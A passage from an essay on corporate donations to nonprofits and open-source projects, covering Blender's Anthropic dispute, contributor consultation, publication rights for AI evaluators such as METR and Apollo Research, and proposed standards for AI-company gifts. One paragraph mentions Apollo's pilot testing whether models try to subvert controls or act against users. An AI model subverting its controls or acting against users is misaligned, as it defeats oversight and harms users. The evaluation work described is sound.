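A gift-acceptance policy sets out which donors an organisation will take money from, on what terms, and who decides. All 12 nonprofits in Feilhauer's study had excluded whole industries. For example, a humanitarian foundation refused arms, alcohol and tobacco companies, and the conservation group refused oil, car and nuclear power companies and those that release genetically modified organisms.

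The nonprofits had also reorganised to manage the companies they did accept. Most hired account managers, who watched for scandals at their assigned companies, and involved board members so that a company's executives would deal with someone of similar rank. Most medium-sized groups and all the large ones had a formal screening procedure, in which staff rated the risk of a partnership and senior managers or a committee then approved or rejected it. They also set up central teams so that a multinational company couldn't get easier terms from one national office than from another.

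All 12 groups required contracts. The conservation group made sure every contract included its right to criticise the company publicly, a direct defence against co-optation. Another group insisted on partnerships of at least three years, mainly to have time to change how the company behaved.

Feilhauer did not test whether these safeguards worked, and some of them create new conflicts of interest. Account managers are supposed to watch companies for trouble, but their jobs depend on having corporate partners, and many of the nonprofits planned to acquire more. One group relied on an outside partner to vet high-risk companies for free, which is an in-kind gift. Smaller groups could afford only some of the measures.

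Even the better-staffed groups felt pressure to accept doubtful partners. One manager wanted to work only with committed companies that had good reputations, but said "we do not have that luxury". Several also thought that a partnership with a controversial company could do more good because the company has more to change. This may be true, but an organisation that needs the money also has a motive to believe it.

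The Blender Foundation had a written policy before Blender's dispute over Anthropic. The policy says that donors contribute "without acquiring decision-making power over the project's direction" and that a company's participation "does not imply alignment between Blender and the donor's mission, products, or strategy". The only requirement for joining is to support Blender's mission of building the best free and open-source 3D software.

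The policy is a reasonable answer to the fear that Anthropic would control the roadmap. It did little to address the objection that Blender should not be associated with an AI company at all. Its only condition was support for the mission, so it gave the foundation no grounds for refusing Anthropic. It also didn't require anyone to consult contributors first. The policy promises a "deliberate balance" between individual and corporate money but gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell when the foundation has lost that balance.

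Comments quoted from GamingOnLinux (2026), a news site, show both concerns. One user had been ready to give the usual answer that Blender can take anyone's money without giving them influence, and was surprised by how big the row was. Another would accept AI tools in Blender only if they ran offline and had been trained on public, freely licensed data. The funding policy supports the first user's argument but does not address the second user's conditions.

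The Blender Foundation's practice also weakened its written policy. The foundation offered to hear corporate members' views on the roadmap, so users who read the policy could reasonably wonder what those members were paying for. Siddi has since promised stronger procedures for accepting donations, within the existing policy.

### Consulting contributors

A steward that consults contributors before it signs a deal no longer has to guess how many people would leave, and it can change the terms before anyone feels betrayed. Blender consulted contributors only after it had announced Anthropic's membership.

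The foundation also chose which contributors to consult, and it may have heard from the people it already knew best. An open vote would be harder to steer, but somebody would still have to decide who can vote and how much each vote counts.

In the earlier example, 20 of a platform's 1,000 contributors do half the work in equal shares. With one vote each, those 20 have 2 per cent of the vote. If votes are proportional to work, they have 50 per cent. If six of the 20 work for the company offering the gift, proportional voting would give them 15 per cent of the vote on their own employer's gift, so the steward would need a rule that they abstain.

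Confidentiality makes early consultation difficult, because a company may not want the public to know about an offer that contributors then reject. A steward could instead ask contributors in advance about kinds of donor and gift, including which gifts can go through without debate. Blender's experience is encouraging, but it is a single case of consultation after the event, so it doesn't show that an earlier discussion would have prevented the anger.

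### Publication rights for AI evaluators

An organisation that tests a company's products from the inside needs a different protection, the right to publish its findings. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that METR would publish its results. It also said that evaluators should neither hold shares in the company they assess nor depend on it. In November OpenAI announced narrower pilots with four organisations.

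| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove material in categories set in advance, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
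| Openness about limits | METR can reveal that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo Research, one of the four, can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the details of Anthropic's terms, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives the details of OpenAI's. OpenAI's protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict staff moves between an evaluator and the company it evaluates.

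METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report under Anthropic's terms, appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators said that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

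Redactions can therefore fit narrow categories and still remove most of what a reader would need to check a report. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

METR's right to disclose the redactions has already proved useful. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the complete report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to withhold a confidential copy from the committee, and asked for one by 11 December. If METR had been forbidden to mention the redactions, as Epoch AI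 was for a time forbidden to name OpenAI publicly as FrontierMath's sponsor, the committee might not have known what to ask for.

METR has also published conclusions that a company would not have chosen. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that a certain risk was very low. METR (2026) released both its original review and a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that people read the original. Publishing both versions is an easy safeguard that lets readers see how an evaluator's opinion changed after the company responded.

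OpenAI's arrangement shows a limit of publication rights. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project of only six weeks.

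Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people would investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo called the right to explain the pilot's conditions and limits essential. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo could not determine whether the models would act against users. An evaluator can be free to publish everything it finds and still find little if the company decides what it may examine. But the right to explain the limits let Apollo disclose them before anyone mistook a lack of findings for evidence that the models behaved well.

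Both arrangements leave evaluators dependent on companies for access. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, even though the company believes evaluators should be independent. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support independent evaluators, including their funding and access. Unlike a publication clause, a legal right of access would prevent a company from ending an assessment it disliked.

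### Proposed standards for gifts from AI companies

Most charities that accept donated AI tools or staff have far less bargaining power than METR. In August 2026 Keosha Varela argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that they need federal and sector-wide standards for such gifts. Varela had in mind programmes such as Anthropic's Claude Corps, a $150 million scheme that gives nonprofits trained fellows, grants and AI tools.

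Varela wants nonprofits and the communities they serve to meet and settle several questions before anyone writes the standards. Recipients should have at least an equal say in how AI tools read and store their data, which may include records of abuse or homelessness, and in whether companies can train models on it. Before accepting a tool, they should decide how they could switch to another and what they will do when the free period ends. They should also ask whether their data and knowledge are worth more to the company than its gift is worth to them.

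The advice on switching is the most useful for protecting independence, since a free tool can be expensive to replace. Common standards would also help small charities that can't negotiate alone. If one refuses bad terms, the company can offer them to another, but this is harder when most charities follow the same rules.

Some of Varela's other proposals would increase dependence. One is that companies give nonprofits shares as well as tools, so that nonprofits benefit from the growth of AI. A nonprofit that kept the shares would gain whenever the company did, which is why Anthropic doesn't want its evaluators to hold any. Selling the shares immediately would solve most of the problem, but the nonprofit would lose the future gains that Varela wants it to have.

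Varela also proposes that companies subsidise the salaries of fellows whom nonprofits hire permanently. This would keep knowledge inside the nonprofit, but the company could endanger a fellow's job by ending the subsidy. A fixed sum paid at the start would be safer. A third proposal is that companies make continuing payments to civic institutions, partly to repair harm from data centres. Local groups that receive these payments could become reluctant to oppose the next data centre, unless someone other than the company chooses the recipients.

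NTEN, which helps nonprofits with technology, offers them sample policies, and the charity network Independent Sector has announced an expert panel on the ethical use of AI. But Varela found little comprehensive guidance on whether to accept gifts from AI companies or when to negotiate the terms.

### Refusing corporate money

A nonprofit can avoid most of these difficulties by refusing the money, as the Environmental Defense Fund did with McDonald's and the Sierra Club eventually did with the gas industry. Refusal is also easier for supporters to understand than a cap or a redaction clause.

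Refusing corporate money doesn't always make an organisation more independent, because the remaining funders become more important. If a steward with a budget of $10 million refuses one of two companies that each give $2 million, the other's share of the budget rises from 20 to 25 per cent. And if only the most careful nonprofits refuse, companies will give more to the rest, whose views will then get more attention.

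The effect of losing corporate funding depends on what the money pays for. Mozilla would lose most of its income and perhaps its browser engine. The Python Software Foundation would have to delay security work, and small donors would pay for more of Wikipedia's servers.

Blender could replace Anthropic's funding more easily, though its staff would have to find and keep several smaller members. In February 2026 the developer of the video game *Helldivers 2* joined Blender's fund at €30,000 a year, according to CG Channel. Eight members of that size would match Anthropic's €240,000 and leave the foundation much less dependent on any one company.

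Refusal would especially harm research on technology companies, which hold much of the data that researchers need. For this reason, Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not recommend a complete break with industry. They also point out that little public money is available. American federal grants for studying misinformation and disinformation came to $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration, while Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Most of Meta's spending has nothing to do with its effects on society, but if even 1 per cent did, that would be $438 million in a single year, well above the four-year federal total.

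The case for refusing money is strongest when the recipient's main job is to judge the funder, and when the work could continue without the money. It is much weaker for a steward whose users mostly want working software, if the steward can lose the donor without a crisis. A steward can also accept the money once and decline an ongoing relationship, as Blender did, but it must then find another way to pay its developers when the donation runs out.
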